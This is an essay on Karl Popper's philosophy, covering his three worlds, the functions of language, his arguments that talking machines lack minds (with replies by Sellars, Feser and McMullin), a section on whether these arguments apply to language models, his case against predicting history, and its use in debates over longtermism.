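# Karl Popper on why computers are not minds, and his footnotes on reducing suffering

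## Who Popper was and the ideas his arguments rest on

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher of science and politics, best known for the view that scientists can refute a theory but can never prove one. He also denied that computers have minds, most fully in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neuroscientist John Eccles, and he argued that nobody can predict how human knowledge will grow. In a few notes to his main political work, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed that public policy should aim to minimize avoidable suffering. Later writers built a moral theory on those notes. These positions rest on a theory of how knowledge grows, a division of reality into three "worlds", an account of what language does, and an attempt to explain how reasons can guide people without forcing them.

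Popper grew up in Vienna, the son of a lawyer who owned some 10,000 books. He left school at sixteen, was briefly a Communist, and turned against Marxism in 1919 after he watched police shoot unarmed young socialists at a demonstration that Communists had engineered. He trained as a cabinetmaker and then as a schoolteacher, and took a doctorate in 1928 with the psychologist Karl Bühler as one of his examiners. His first published book, on the logic of science, appeared in 1934 and brought him an admiring letter from Einstein. But anti-Semitism closed Austrian universities to him because he was of Jewish descent, and in 1937 he took a lectureship in Christchurch, New Zealand. Watkins, a philosopher who attended his lectures as a student, writes in the memoir *Karl Raimund Popper* (1997) that Popper taught every philosophy course there himself and had to find his own paper for the manuscript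 of *The Open Society*, which his wife Hennie typed and retyped. The book helped him get a post at the London School of Economics, where he taught from January 1946 until he retired in 1969.

### Guesses and refutations

Popper's theory of knowledge is called critical rationalism. He took the standard view to be that scientists collect observations and generalise from them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had pointed out that this generalising step is invalid, since no number of observed cases guarantees the next one. Popper agreed, and concluded that science does not use the step. Instead, a scientist starts from a problem, guesses at a solution, deduces a prediction that an observation could contradict, and tests it. A single A that is not X refutes the claim that all As are X, although no number of favourable cases can prove it.

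The test that most impressed him took place in 1919. If light falls towards the sun as ordinary matter does, Newton's theory implies that starlight grazing the sun bends by a very small angle. Einstein's theory implies an angle about twice as large. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues photographed the stars around the sun during an eclipse and found a displacement close to Einstein's figure, so the Newtonian guess failed. Popper held that physicists could keep Einstein's theory for the time being, because it had passed a test that it might easily have failed, but that passing did not make it true or even probable.

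Refutation is less certain in practice than in logic. The failed prediction followed from Newton's law together with an assumption about light, and a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise is false. Measurements can also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he responded that scientists have to agree to accept an observation report, much as a jury agrees on a verdict, by rules and on evidence. They may later overturn that decision, so a refutation is as provisional as the theory it removes.

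Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, compressed the process into a formula:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's formula, P₁ is the problem, TT a tentative theory, EE the elimination of errors by criticism and testing, and P₂ the new problem that results, which in a healthy science is deeper than the old one. He applied the same formula to living things. When a species solves the problem of producing offspring, parents and young begin to suffocate one another, and some organisms solve this new problem by evolving a way to scatter their offspring. A badly adapted organism dies with its solution, but human beings can put a guess into words, examine it as something separate from themselves, and reject it without dying.

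### Three worlds

Popper thought that a guess put into words differs enough from the state of mind of the person who made it to need a new category. *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978) describes the resulting three categories. World 1 consists of physical things, such as stones, stars, plants, animals and radiation. World 2 consists of mental states and experiences, such as pains, perceptions and decisions. World 3 consists of the products of the human mind considered for their content, such as theories, problems, proofs, symphonies, constitutions and plans. Many of these have physical embodiments. A copy of *Hamlet* is paper and ink and belongs to World 1, but the play that all the copies and performances have in common belongs to World 3.

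This set him against physicalism, which he more often called "materialism", the view that physical causes fully explain every physical event. Some physicalists deny that there are mental events at all. Others hold the identity theory, which says that each mental event is an event in the brain, so that a pain is some activity of nerve cells. Popper was an interactionist, meaning he held that mental and physical events differ in kind and cause one another, as when a decision moves an arm or a blow on the head ends a train of thought. He did not believe in a soul made of separate stuff. Frederick (2010) notes in *Popper and Free Will* that Popper's dualism was one of properties, on which a person has mental features distinct from the physical ones.

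Popper also didn't think physicalism was absurd. He wrote in *Objective Knowledge* that chemistry was well on the way to a real reduction to physics, because scientists were learning to deduce its findings from physical principles. Someone might one day do the same for psychology, though he thought this less likely. He was annoyed by the shortcut of declaring that talk about feelings is already talk about the body. By that method, he said, people could have declared all chemical states physical at the outset and never learned any chemistry.

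Popper argued that World 3 is real by starting from a test physicalists already use. Physicists count magnetic fields as real because fields act on things one can see and handle. He argued that scientific theories pass the same test, because physicists used special relativity in building the atom bomb, and the bomb changed World 1 a great deal. An obvious reply is that Einstein's thinking, or the events in his brain, caused this change together with some printed papers, and that "the theory" is just a manner of speaking about them.

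Popper answered by separating the act of thinking from what someone thinks. Acts of thinking happen at a time and a place, and one can cause another, as when Faraday's papers set Maxwell thinking. But only the contents of thoughts can contradict each other, follow from one another, or be true or false. A theory also has consequences that its author never thought of. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, he had not yet seen that E = mc² followed from it. He discovered this some months later.

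The sharpest of Popper's examples concerns a mistake. The German logician Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from logic, in a work called *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*. His axioms allowed him to form the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Call it R. Then

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R,

which is a contradiction, and in Frege's logic a contradiction ruins everything. Bertrand Russell came upon the problem while working on a manuscript of his own and wrote to Frege, whose book was by then partly in print.

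Popper argued that the contradiction had been in Frege's theory for years before Russell's letter. During those years nobody had it in mind, and nobody's brain was disposed to make them agree with the sentence "this manuscript contains an inconsistent theory". So the inconsistency was neither a mental state nor a brain state. But it affected what Frege did. Had the system been consistent, Russell's proof would not have applied to it, and Frege could not have convinced himself by working through the proof. He did convince himself, was badly shaken, and wrote that arithmetic was tottering. Writing those words on paper was a physical event. Popper concluded that a fact in World 3 helped cause an event in World 1 through Frege's understanding of that fact, which belongs to World 2. If he is right, World 1 is not closed, because some physical events have causes outside it.

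The Frege example is persuasive on the independence of content, which Popper said would stand even if all mental states turned out to be brain states. It gives weaker support to the claim that content has causal effects. An identity theorist can agree that the contradiction was there all along and say that Frege's brain, once he had read the letter, worked through the proof and reached its conclusion. The oddness of seven explains why seven marbles cannot be divided equally between two children, but it does not move the marbles. Perhaps the inconsistency explains Frege's dismay in the same way, without causing it. To rule this out, Popper needs a further premise, that no purely physical process could amount to grasping a proof, and the Frege example does not supply it.

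### Four functions of language

Contents need a language, and Popper thought that most theories of language leave out its most important part. He adopted Bühler's three functions of language and added a fourth, the argumentative. In the *expressive* function, an outward sign shows an inner state, as a yawn does, or in Popper's sense a thermometer. In the *signalling* function, the sign sets off a reaction in someone or something else, as when a bird's danger call makes the flock take off. The *descriptive* function adds statements that can be true or false, and the *argumentative* function adds reasons that can be valid or invalid.

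Each higher function needs the ones below it. A bird's call can alarm the flock only if the bird's state shows outwardly, so signalling requires expression. Someone who tells a friend that the bridge is down describes the bridge, truly or falsely, and also expresses her belief and prompts a response in him. In an argument, someone offers statements as grounds for another statement, so arguing requires description. The lower functions can occur without the higher ones, since birds signal without describing and people often describe things without arguing.

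The line between signalling and describing is sometimes blurred. Popper allowed that a honeybee's dance may convey a fact about where food lies, and that a thermograph, an instrument that records temperature on paper, gives a correct description unless it breaks down. But neither can lie, and he placed such cases in a lower half of the descriptive function, below the point at which an animal can form a false description.

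Popper's complaint against physicalists and behaviourists starts here. A causal account of speech can describe the speaker's state and the effect of the noise on the listener. Popper thought it could therefore cover only expression and signalling. Someone who considers only those two functions can't tell a rational argument from propaganda or a threat, since all three come from a speaker and change what a listener does. Whether causal accounts have this limit is open to dispute, which matters because Popper used the same reasoning against talking machines.

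Description and argument also link the scheme to critical rationalism. An expectation I have never put into words is part of me, and I can hardly criticise it. Once I state it, it becomes a World 3 object, and anyone can look for errors in it.

### Clouds, clocks and plastic control

Even if aims and theories affect what people do, it is unclear how they could do so in a world that runs on physical law. Popper took up this question in "Of Clouds and Clocks", a 1965 lecture in memory of the American physicist Arthur Compton. He described a scale with irregular, disorderly and hard-to-predict things, such as clouds or a swarm of gnats, at one end and a good pendulum clock at the other. Most things lie somewhere between, with a puppy nearer the clouds than an old dog. A physical determinist believes that everything is really a clock, and that some things seem like clouds only because we do not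 yet know how they work. Popper called this a nightmare because deliberation would change nothing, and the physical state of the world long ago would already have settled every sentence anyone would write.

Quantum physics seemed to offer a way out of determinism, since on the usual reading some atomic events have no determining cause. Compton had sketched a model of a momentous human decision in which an amplifier magnifies a single quantum jump until it either sets off an explosion or prevents one. Popper replied in the lecture (the website Information Philosopher reprints long extracts) that this is a model of someone who cannot make up his mind and tosses a penny. A driver in an emergency may decide in some such way, but a person who weighs reasons does not. Hume, and after him Moritz Schlick of the Vienna Circle, had held that nothing lies between necessity and chance. Popper thought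 this absurd, and said that rational action requires "something intermediate between perfect clouds and perfect clocks".

Frederick recounts that Popper later withdrew part of the objection. He came to accept that the quantum jumps might only supply a range of possibilities, with the decision lying in the selection among them, which need not be random. But he kept a second objection. Quantum laws fix how often each kind of event occurs in the long run, so a mind that could only choose within them would have to choose each alternative in a set proportion over many repetitions. Popper thought this left too little freedom, and he wanted minds to be able to interfere with statistical physical laws as well as strict ones.

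To describe the middle ground, he started from an illustration of Compton's, which *Freedom And Plastic Control* (1972) quotes. Compton had promised to lecture in New Haven on a certain day. In the meantime his work took him to the Rocky Mountains and to Italy, yet the audience turned up, confident that he would be there. Compton remarked that his arrival, considered as a physical event, was fantastically improbable. An agreement, which is an abstract thing, made it likely. Popper called the influence of such things "plastic control". An aim, a rule or a theory excludes some possibilities and favours others, but it leaves room for choice, and the person under its control can criticise it and change it. Once a composer has begun a fugue, for example, the rules of the form narrow the choices without dictating the next bar, and a good composer occasionally breaks one.

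This picture of deliberation is attractive, but Frederick, who is otherwise sympathetic, identifies a gap in it as an account of freedom. If the aim settles what the composer does, he is not free, and if it leaves something unsettled, that remainder looks like chance again, though it was supposed to be where his freedom lay. The account fits snap decisions even less well, because the driver in the emergency has no time to consult any theory, and we still call his action his own.

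Frederick tries to help by using another of Popper's ideas, that probabilities measure real tendencies in a situation, or "propensities". A fair coin has a propensity of 0.5 to show heads if it lands on a hard floor, and a smaller one if it lands in mud, where it may stick on its edge. Frederick proposes that thinking shifts propensities. Suppose someone who needs to save money considers what she might give up, and each argument makes some decisions more likely and others less. Once she decides to cancel a subscription, it becomes much more probable, though never certain, that her hand will dial the number. This explains how free people can be fairly predictable, but not why the decision, which had a probability below 1 until she made it, was up to her rather than luck. Frederick goes outside Popper's work to explain that, using Jennifer Hornsby's analysis of action.

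## Why Popper held that a talking, reasoning computer has no mind

Popper first set out his case against talking machines in *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953), a seven-page conference paper. He argued that no purely physical account can cover describing and arguing, the two higher functions of language. He had announced the paper's main idea in December 1952 in a letter to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had sent him *The Sensory Order*, a book on the foundations of psychology. In the letter, which the philosopher Edward Feser quotes in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2011), Popper wrote that Hayek's book amounted to a sketch of a causal theory of the mind, and that he thought he could show that no such theory was true.

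### The thermometer and the forged banknote

A wall thermometer shows its own state, and it may prompt someone to fetch a coat. It also seems to describe the temperature, and a self-registering one even does so in writing. Yet we hold the maker responsible for the description, not the instrument. Popper concluded that a thermometer describes no more than his pen does, since both are things that people describe with. (By 1977 he had softened this a little for recording instruments.)

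Popper expected critics to object that a thermometer is too simple, so he granted that a machine could be built to behave however they liked. He imagined one with a lens and a speaking apparatus that says "cat" or "dog" when the animal appears, and sometimes "I don't know". Its builders could make it answer only when asked, or complain now and then that it is tired and wants to be left alone. Popper thought that anyone who believed this machine was describing cats was making the same mistake as a person who knows nothing about radio and thinks the set is arguing. We stop making the mistake once we understand the mechanism. He said the same of a man conditioned to say "cat" when he sees one. The man makes the right sound but does not intend to say anything about the cat, and Popper thought describing requires that intention.

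On this view, two speakers can behave identically although only one is describing anything. Popper held that such a difference is real even if nobody can detect it, which many philosophers at the time would have denied. He gave the example of two pound notes that are physically indistinguishable, down to the serial number. At least one is presumably a forgery, and it remains one even if the forger's work was perfect or every trace of the crime has vanished.

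The banknote example answers that objection, but it isn't enough to support Popper's conclusion. It shows that two things can differ even when no test can now tell them apart. But a note is genuine because of where it came from, and printing a note is a physical event, so the example does not show that people differ from talking machines in some non-physical way. It also does not show that the machine is the counterfeit. Origin matters very little for a kidney, since an organ grown in a laboratory that did all the work of a kidney would be one. Popper needed a reason to think that minds are more like banknotes than like kidneys.

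### The machine that says "Mike"

Popper also made an argument he considered stronger, about naming, the simplest way of using words to describe. He reasoned that if no causal process could amount to naming, none could amount to describing or arguing either.

Suppose a machine plays the word "Mike" through a loudspeaker whenever a ginger cat appears in front of its lens. Popper argued that this chain of causes is not the relation between the cat and its name, because the chain neither starts with the cat nor stops with the word. The machine was already in a state of readiness to respond before the cat appeared, and some further state follows the word. Nothing in the physical situation singles out the cat as the first link or determines whether the name is the whole sound or only its last part, "Ike". We choose the two ends because we already understand what a name is. According to Popper,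 a speaker who names the cat must know that "Mike" is its name by some convention, and must intend to use the word that way.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars accepted most of this argument but rejected its conclusion in *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (1954). He agreed that nobody can define "this word is about that thing" in purely causal terms. But nobody can define "we ought to keep our promises" that way either, and few people infer that the world contains a separate realm of ought-facts. Sellars thought that talk about meaning, like talk of obligation, does something other than describe. A teacher who says that the German word *Mond* means "moon" is showing an English speaker how Germans use the word by giving him one he already uses in the same way. If she isn't describing a relation between the word and the moon, a physical account of the world doesn't have to include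 one.

Popper published an answer in the same journal, *Analysis*, in 1955. His original paper had an example that Sellars's account does not obviously cover. A station-master signals to a signalman that a train is leaving. Popper asked whether the signalman might understand the message perfectly and yet, for some reason, act as if he had misunderstood it. This seems to be a question of fact about the signalman, and it is hard to see how explaining the use of a word could settle it. But if Popper relies on this example, he needs to show that understanding is non-physical, and the difficulty of defining the name relation no longer shows that for him.

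He ended the paper by comparing two remarks. The presence of Mike, a cat, may be one of the physical causes of someone's saying "Here is Mike". When she says "In that case your argument is contradictory", she has noticed a contradiction, which is not a physical object she could see. Popper concluded that a person who acts on such a realisation starts a chain of physical events that had no sufficient physical cause.

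### Whether a brain can make a logical mistake

Computers also detect contradictions, through physical causes alone. Popper addressed this difficulty in *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of *The Self and Its Brain*. He began with an argument that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made in 1932. Haldane said that if chemical processes in his brain produce his opinions, then the laws of chemistry determine them, not the laws of logic, and he has no reason to think them true. Epicurus had used much the same argument against determinism. Haldane withdrew his argument in 1954, and Popper agreed that it fails as it stands, because a computer obeys both the laws of physics and the laws of logic.

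Popper then tried to repair the argument in a dialogue between an interactionist and a physicalist. The interactionist points out that computers follow logic because people designed them to, using a great deal of logical theory. The physicalist replies that natural selection shaped the brain, and that success, failure and schooling trained it further, with a teacher working on a pupil much as a designer works on a computer. They nearly agree up to this point, but the interactionist then asks whether computers and brains ever go wrong and, if so, what standard they fall short of.

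The physicalist suggests other computers or logic textbooks, but these contain errors too. He then suggests the principles that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept them because they are valid, or whether they are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist sees that choosing the first option would mean accepting a standard that is not a physical thing, so he says instead that the correct ways of reasoning are those that have proved useful in the struggle for life.

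In the dialogue, Popper replies that an inference is valid if and only if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. A valid inference from true premises therefore has a true conclusion, but the conclusion need not be useful, even if the premises are. For example, one can validly derive "1 = 1" from a highly informative theory, and the result is true but useless. So "valid" cannot mean "useful". If the physicalist answers that logic as a whole is useful, he admits that logic exists over and above the ways people happen to talk.

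The interactionist also observes that two computers can follow the same logic however much they differ physically, while a tiny physical fault can stop one of two nearly identical computers from following it. He infers that conforming to logic is not a physical property. Many philosophers since have accepted the observation and remained physicalists. Corkscrews can also have many different shapes and be made of many materials, and nobody thinks they have a non-physical part.

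Popper argued that a materialist has no right to say that rational argument supports materialism, because materialism turns the standards of argument into an illusion, or at best an ideology. He did not claim to have refuted materialism, which he said might be true.

Even this seems to me to go too far. The dialogue makes a good case that "mistake" implies a standard, and that the standard is not physical. But someone who holds that thinkers are purely physical can accept this. She can say that validity is abstract, like the number seven, and that brains are physical things that sometimes meet the standard and sometimes miss it. On Popper's own account, a computer already does this. He can answer that minds designed the computer to meet the standard, but his physicalist has explained how selection and learning might shape a brain to meet it, and the interactionist agrees that both played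 a part.

Feser (2012) calls Popper's argument against computational theories of mind sketchy, but sees it as a forerunner of John Searle's later arguments. In his own version, quoted in *Feser on Popper contra computationalism* (2013), Feser adds a premise that Popper left unstated, that material processes have their effects only through their physical properties. If so, the validity of a proof never helps to make a brain accept it. The obvious reply again appeals to the computer. The validity of a step does not move electrons, but engineers arranged the circuits so that the electrons go where a valid step requires, and this arrangement makes the machine reliable.

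### Turing's challenge

Later in *The Self and Its Brain*, Popper wrote that he would say "without hesitation" that computers cannot think, and he predicted that nobody would be able to build an electronic computer with conscious subjective experience. McMullin (1992) quotes the passage in *Artificial Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis in computer science.

Popper knew he was contradicting Alan Turing, whom he greatly admired. In 1950 Turing had proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then says which is which. Turing suggested that a machine passes if interrogators are right less than 70 per cent of the time. As Popper put it, Turing challenged others to specify a respect in which a man is superior to a computer, and promised to build a computer that would refute them. Popper advised his readers to decline the challenge, because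 any sufficiently precise specification could in principle serve as a program, so Turing would always win, and because the contest would be about behaviour, not experience.

The advice is consistent with what he had granted in 1953, but it fits poorly with his treatment of human beings. In *Materialism Criticized* he maintained that anyone can test the theory that other people have conscious experiences. He described a drawing in which a slanting line crosses three parallel, equally spaced lines, so that the middle one must cut it in half. Further lines make the halves look unequal. Almost everyone who sees it accepts the proof that the halves are equal but still says they look unequal. Popper thought the most direct explanation of these reports was that people have visual experiences that can differ from what they know. He admitted that the test works only if we take the reports seriously.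 Since a machine could be built to any behavioural specification, one could be built to give the same reports, but he would not have taken those seriously. He therefore needed an independent reason for trusting people's reports and dismissing the machine's.

### The arguments from evolution and from undiscovered theorems

Popper had two further arguments against the view that minds are physical, and either would supply such a reason if it worked. One starts from Darwin's theory of natural selection. If physical causes fully explain every physical event, then nerves and muscles fully explain a trip to the dentist. An identity theorist adds that some of those nerve events are also a pain, but this explains nothing further about the trip. Since natural selection favours only what makes a difference, Popper concluded that an identity theorist who is also a Darwinian cannot explain why pain evolved.

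McMullin found the gap in this argument. If somebody proposed that a certain brain state is the belief that it will rain, but that state made people remark that there aren't any aardvarks any more, we would reject the proposal, because a brain state can only be that belief if it has roughly the same effects. Selection works on those effects, so explaining why the brain state evolved also partly explains why the belief did. Popper can resist this conclusion only by assuming that all the physical effects could occur without a mind, which an identity theorist denies.

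The assumption also creates a problem for Popper. His account requires consciousness to do something useful, since otherwise it could not have evolved. Yet he also grants that a machine without consciousness might do everything we do. He can perhaps reconcile these claims by comparing consciousness to heart muscle. A mechanical pump can move blood without muscle, but that doesn't mean the muscle in a heart does nothing. On this reading, evolution produced intelligent behaviour by means of consciousness, and engineers have found another way to produce it. This is coherent, but it means we cannot use natural selection to determine whether a given machine produces its behaviour with or without consciousness.

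Popper's other argument concerns theorems that nobody has yet thought of. Such a theorem has no physical embodiment and exists in no one's mind, so he thought it could not be reduced to anything in World 1 or World 2. But it can affect what a mathematician finds and publishes. Because he held that World 3 affects the physical world only through minds, he concluded that minds must be able to grasp World 3 in a way that physical things cannot.

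Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who reviewed the book in 1979, found this ludicrous. He said one might as well claim that Euclid's theorems interact with pine boards when he puts a brace on a sagging gate. He also complained that Popper never says what sort of causation is at work when a thought interacts with a theory. McMullin quotes the review at length but thought it careless. Euclid's theorems are in plenty of books and heads, so the gate is not an example of an *undiscovered* theorem acting on anything.

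McMullin's own objection is that Popper argues in a circle. Minds can grasp theorems, and boards and stones cannot, but this does not show that no physical thing can. If the identity theory is right, brains are physical things that grasp theorems. To exclude this, Popper has to assume that minds are not physical, which is what he set out to prove.

McMullin also offers a better example than the gate: a program that proves theorems from axioms and rules of inference. At the start, the program contains no statement of a particular theorem, not even as a guess. But if the axioms are consistent and the rules sound, it will never prove the theorem's negation, and it may eventually prove the theorem. The unproved theorem constrains the program just as it constrains a mathematician, yet Popper held that such programs have no minds. McMullin infers that the theorem was implicit in the axioms, which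 are physically embodied, so nothing outside the physical world had to act on the program.

Perhaps Popper meant something stronger, that a theorem can influence a mathematician's thoughts and lead her to it before she has any inkling of it. McMullin considers this reading and rejects it as foreign to Popper's philosophy. Popper always denied that we receive knowledge from the world. He thought that we guess, and at most find out from the world that we were wrong, so it would be strange for him to make an exception for World 3.

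McMullin calls himself a metaphysical dualist and says he believes that no program could be a mind. He finds physicalism repugnant because he thinks it abolishes freedom and responsibility, but he denies that Popper proved it false.

### Feser's defence of the argument about naming

None of these objections applies to the argument about the machine that says "Mike", which relies on neither evolution nor undiscovered theorems. In his 2011 paper, Feser judged that no causal theorist had yet answered it. His fuller version, in *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V* (Feser, 2008), begins with someone flipping a switch. Current reaches a lamp, light bounces off a cat on a mat and enters an observer's eyes, and neurons fire. The observer goes to fetch milk for the cat, drops the bottle, cuts an ankle and kicks the cat. A causal theorist says that one of the brain events represents the cat because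 the cat caused it. Feser asks why the chain starts with the cat, and not with the switch or a photon halfway to the left eye. It starts there because people care about cats, but then the theory relies on minds and their interests to pick out the chain that was supposed to explain how minds represent things.

Feser argues that where a causal chain begins and ends depends on the observer, though causation itself does not. When a reader suggested that evolution might fix these points, he answered that evolution only adds a longer chain with the same problem. The only solution he allows is to return to Aristotle's view that natural things are inherently directed towards certain ends, and he says that a materialist who accepts this has given up materialism.

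I think a physicalist can partly answer this by looking at many occasions instead of one. The observer's brain responds to the cat by lamplight and by daylight, from the left and from the right. The switch and the photons vary, but the cat is there every time, whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. This helps considerably to pick out the cat, but a problem remains. Popper's machine says "Mike" at the sight of any ginger cat. If it says "Mike" when the neighbour's ginger cat walks in, it may have misnamed that cat, or "Mike" may just mean "ginger cat" to the machine. Causes alone do not obviously settle which. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, proposed that a word names Mike if other cats trigger it only because Mike does, while Mike's triggering it does not depend on theirs. Feser mentions such refinements and thinks they change nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether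 any of them works, so Popper's argument is best taken as showing that a single causal chain is not enough for naming.

Popper's argument is also incomplete. He noted that a human response to the cat, considered only as a series of causes, has no more of a beginning or an end than the machine's. His answer was that people know the convention and intend to follow it, but he did not explain how a non-physical intention can be about the cat rather than the light the cat reflects.

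### What language models change

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can do far more than the machine Popper imagined in 1953. They answer questions about almost anything and produce arguments and objections. This does not refute him, because he had already accepted that a machine could behave this way.

They do raise a difficulty for another part of the same paper. Popper allowed that if we found a machine that behaved like a human being and did not understand its mechanism, we might wonder whether it had a mind and whether we should take care not to cause it pain. He thought the question would lapse once we fully understood how the machine was constructed, how to copy it, and who was responsible for its design. Anyone with the files can copy a language model, but it is less clear that the other two conditions are met. Engineers choose the general layout and the training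 text, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts the text well. Nobody writes the rules that lead to a particular answer, and researchers have had limited success in finding them afterwards. Some researchers who study the inner workings of these models have moved from seeking a complete account to more practical goals. So by Popper's own description, we are still at the stage of wondering whether such a machine has a mind.

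He would probably have replied that our ignorance doesn't matter. He said that the situation is the same for all physical machines, however complicated, and engineers do know every arithmetical step that a model performs, even if they can't say what the steps accomplish together. But if knowing the steps is enough, his argument doesn't require full understanding. It relies on the principle that a thing has no mind if physical causes account for everything it does. If a future science could explain and copy a brain, this principle would imply that people have no minds. Popper avoided this conclusion because he believed that minds act on brains from outside the physical order and that such a science is therefore impossible. His conclusion that machines have no minds thus depends on his interactionism.

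Responsibility has also become harder to assign. The maker of a thermometer is responsible for its readings because she decided what each mark on the scale would mean. The developers of a language model cannot foresee most of its sentences, and in that respect they are closer to the teacher in Popper's dialogue than to the instrument maker. One could also attribute the sentences to the millions of people who wrote the training text. Popper did allow for a machine that relays arguments from one person to another, and much of what a model produces fits that description, though an argument that no one had made before fits it less well.

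Popper's caution holds up better on the question of experience, though. When a person says that two equal lines look unequal, the simplest explanation is that they look unequal to her. A language model might say the same only because its training text contains many reports by people who had looked at such drawings. Its words are therefore weak evidence that anything looks any way to it, whether or not anything does.

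## What Popper thought machines could not predict or discover

Popper granted that engineers could build a machine to behave in any way they could exactly specify, and denied only that it would have a mind. Still, he thought no machine could fully predict its own future or tell an interesting truth from a dull one. His claim about prediction is a logical one that covers people as well as machines, and it gave him his best-known argument against theories that predict the course of history. His claim about discovery was closer to an observation about the computers of the 1950s.

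### A machine that tries to predict itself

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew all the laws of physics and the position and velocity of every particle. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Popper replaced this intelligence with a machine. He reasoned that people and instruments do physics from inside the world, so if physics makes everything predictable, something inside the world should be able to do the predicting. He then asked whether a machine with perfect knowledge of Newton's laws could predict its own future state.

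The machine first needs a description of its present state. That state includes its memory, and storing the description changes the memory, so the description is out of date as soon as it is complete. Recording the change alters the memory again. The machine is like Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing up the first day of his life.

Even if someone outside supplies an accurate description, the machine still has to calculate, and its calculations are part of what it has to predict. To find its exact state at noon, it must work through everything it will do before noon, and it can't do that faster than it actually does it. It therefore gets the answer at noon or later, too late for a prediction. Another machine of the same build would finish no sooner. A faster machine could predict the slower one, but the faster machine's own behavior would remain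 unpredicted.

Popper also used the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He argued that if someone is going to ask the machine tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent, the machine cannot work out today whether it will be able to answer. This part of his case is weaker, because a machine that printed an error message in reply to every mathematical question could easily predict what it would print.

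Later philosophers found a simpler example. A machine prints 1 if it predicts that its lamp will light and 0 if it predicts that the lamp will stay dark, but its wiring makes the lamp do the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong. Izolda Takács, who traces this line of argument back to Popper's paper, concludes that determinism contradicts itself. But an observer who knew the wiring could predict both the printout and the lamp, so the example does not show that anything happened by chance. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, says it establishes only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to falsify the prediction.

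Popper's conclusion was narrower than Takács's. According to the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, the book in which he returned to these arguments, he accepted that nobody could refute the belief that the future already exists, like the later frames of a film, but he wanted to show that science does not support it. He also argued that, because nobody can measure the present perfectly, a predictor must first work out how precise its measurements need to be. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had shown that, for a body gliding over certain curved surfaces, paths that stay within bounds forever lie arbitrarily close to paths that run off to infinity. No imperfect measurement could therefore establish which kind of path the body was on. A forecast up to a fixed date would need only finite precision, though that might be far beyond any instrument.

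### Why nobody can foretell history

People are also part of the world they try to predict, and what they learn changes what they do. Popper built on this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book he dedicated to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". He used the term "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that allow people to foretell its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so no science of history can predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses.

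Popper considered the premise about knowledge decisive. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's theory and the reasons for accepting it would already have it this year. His formal proof relied on the impossibility of self-prediction, which he extended to whole societies of scientists and machines exchanging results. He credited the technique to a personal communication from Turing in about 1950, the year Turing published his test for thinking machines.

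The argument still allows many predictions. An economist can predict that if a government caps rents far below the market level, landlords will offer fewer flats, and anyone can test that. Popper called such forecasts conditional and contrasted them with unconditional prophecies. He also distinguished laws from trends. The law of gravitation will still hold in a thousand years, but a population keeps growing only while certain conditions last. He thought the central mistake of historicists was to treat trends as laws, and wrote that the historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

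The preface rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not knowing that a discovery is coming. Anyone can predict that thousands of people will have solved tomorrow's crossword by the evening, without knowing a single answer. A health ministry that pays for a vaccine trial can predict that it will know by spring whether the vaccine works. Some features of history may also depend very little on what anyone discovers. Popper allowed for this, since he claimed to exclude prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, but the preface gives no way to measure that extent. The philosopher Peter Urbach attacked Popper's arguments against historicism in 1978, and *Popper on Determinism* (1995) calls his criticism effective.

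### Forecasts about the far future and about AI

The preface found new readers in a dispute over strong longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our acts matter most in deciding what to do. Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, opened the dispute by posting *A case against strong longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible. He addressed the post to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who had argued for strong longtermism. He set out the Popperian argument at length in a sequel, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*.

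Masrani mainly criticised how longtermists estimate the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives in each. If humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species, they get 10¹⁴ future lives. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, they get 10⁴⁵. Masrani thought every such estimate extended a trend without limit. By the same method, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two would be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

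He also thought that longtermists had walked into what Popper called a trap. As a young Communist, Popper had believed that socialism was inevitable, so anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the bloodshed on the way. Masrani saw similar reasoning in the claim that every second's delay in settling space loses trillions of lives. Ben Chugg, who shared a podcast with him, added a companion critique, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020). The charge of irrefutability is also Popper's, and it applies because nothing anyone observes this century could contradict an estimate of how many people will live in the next million years.

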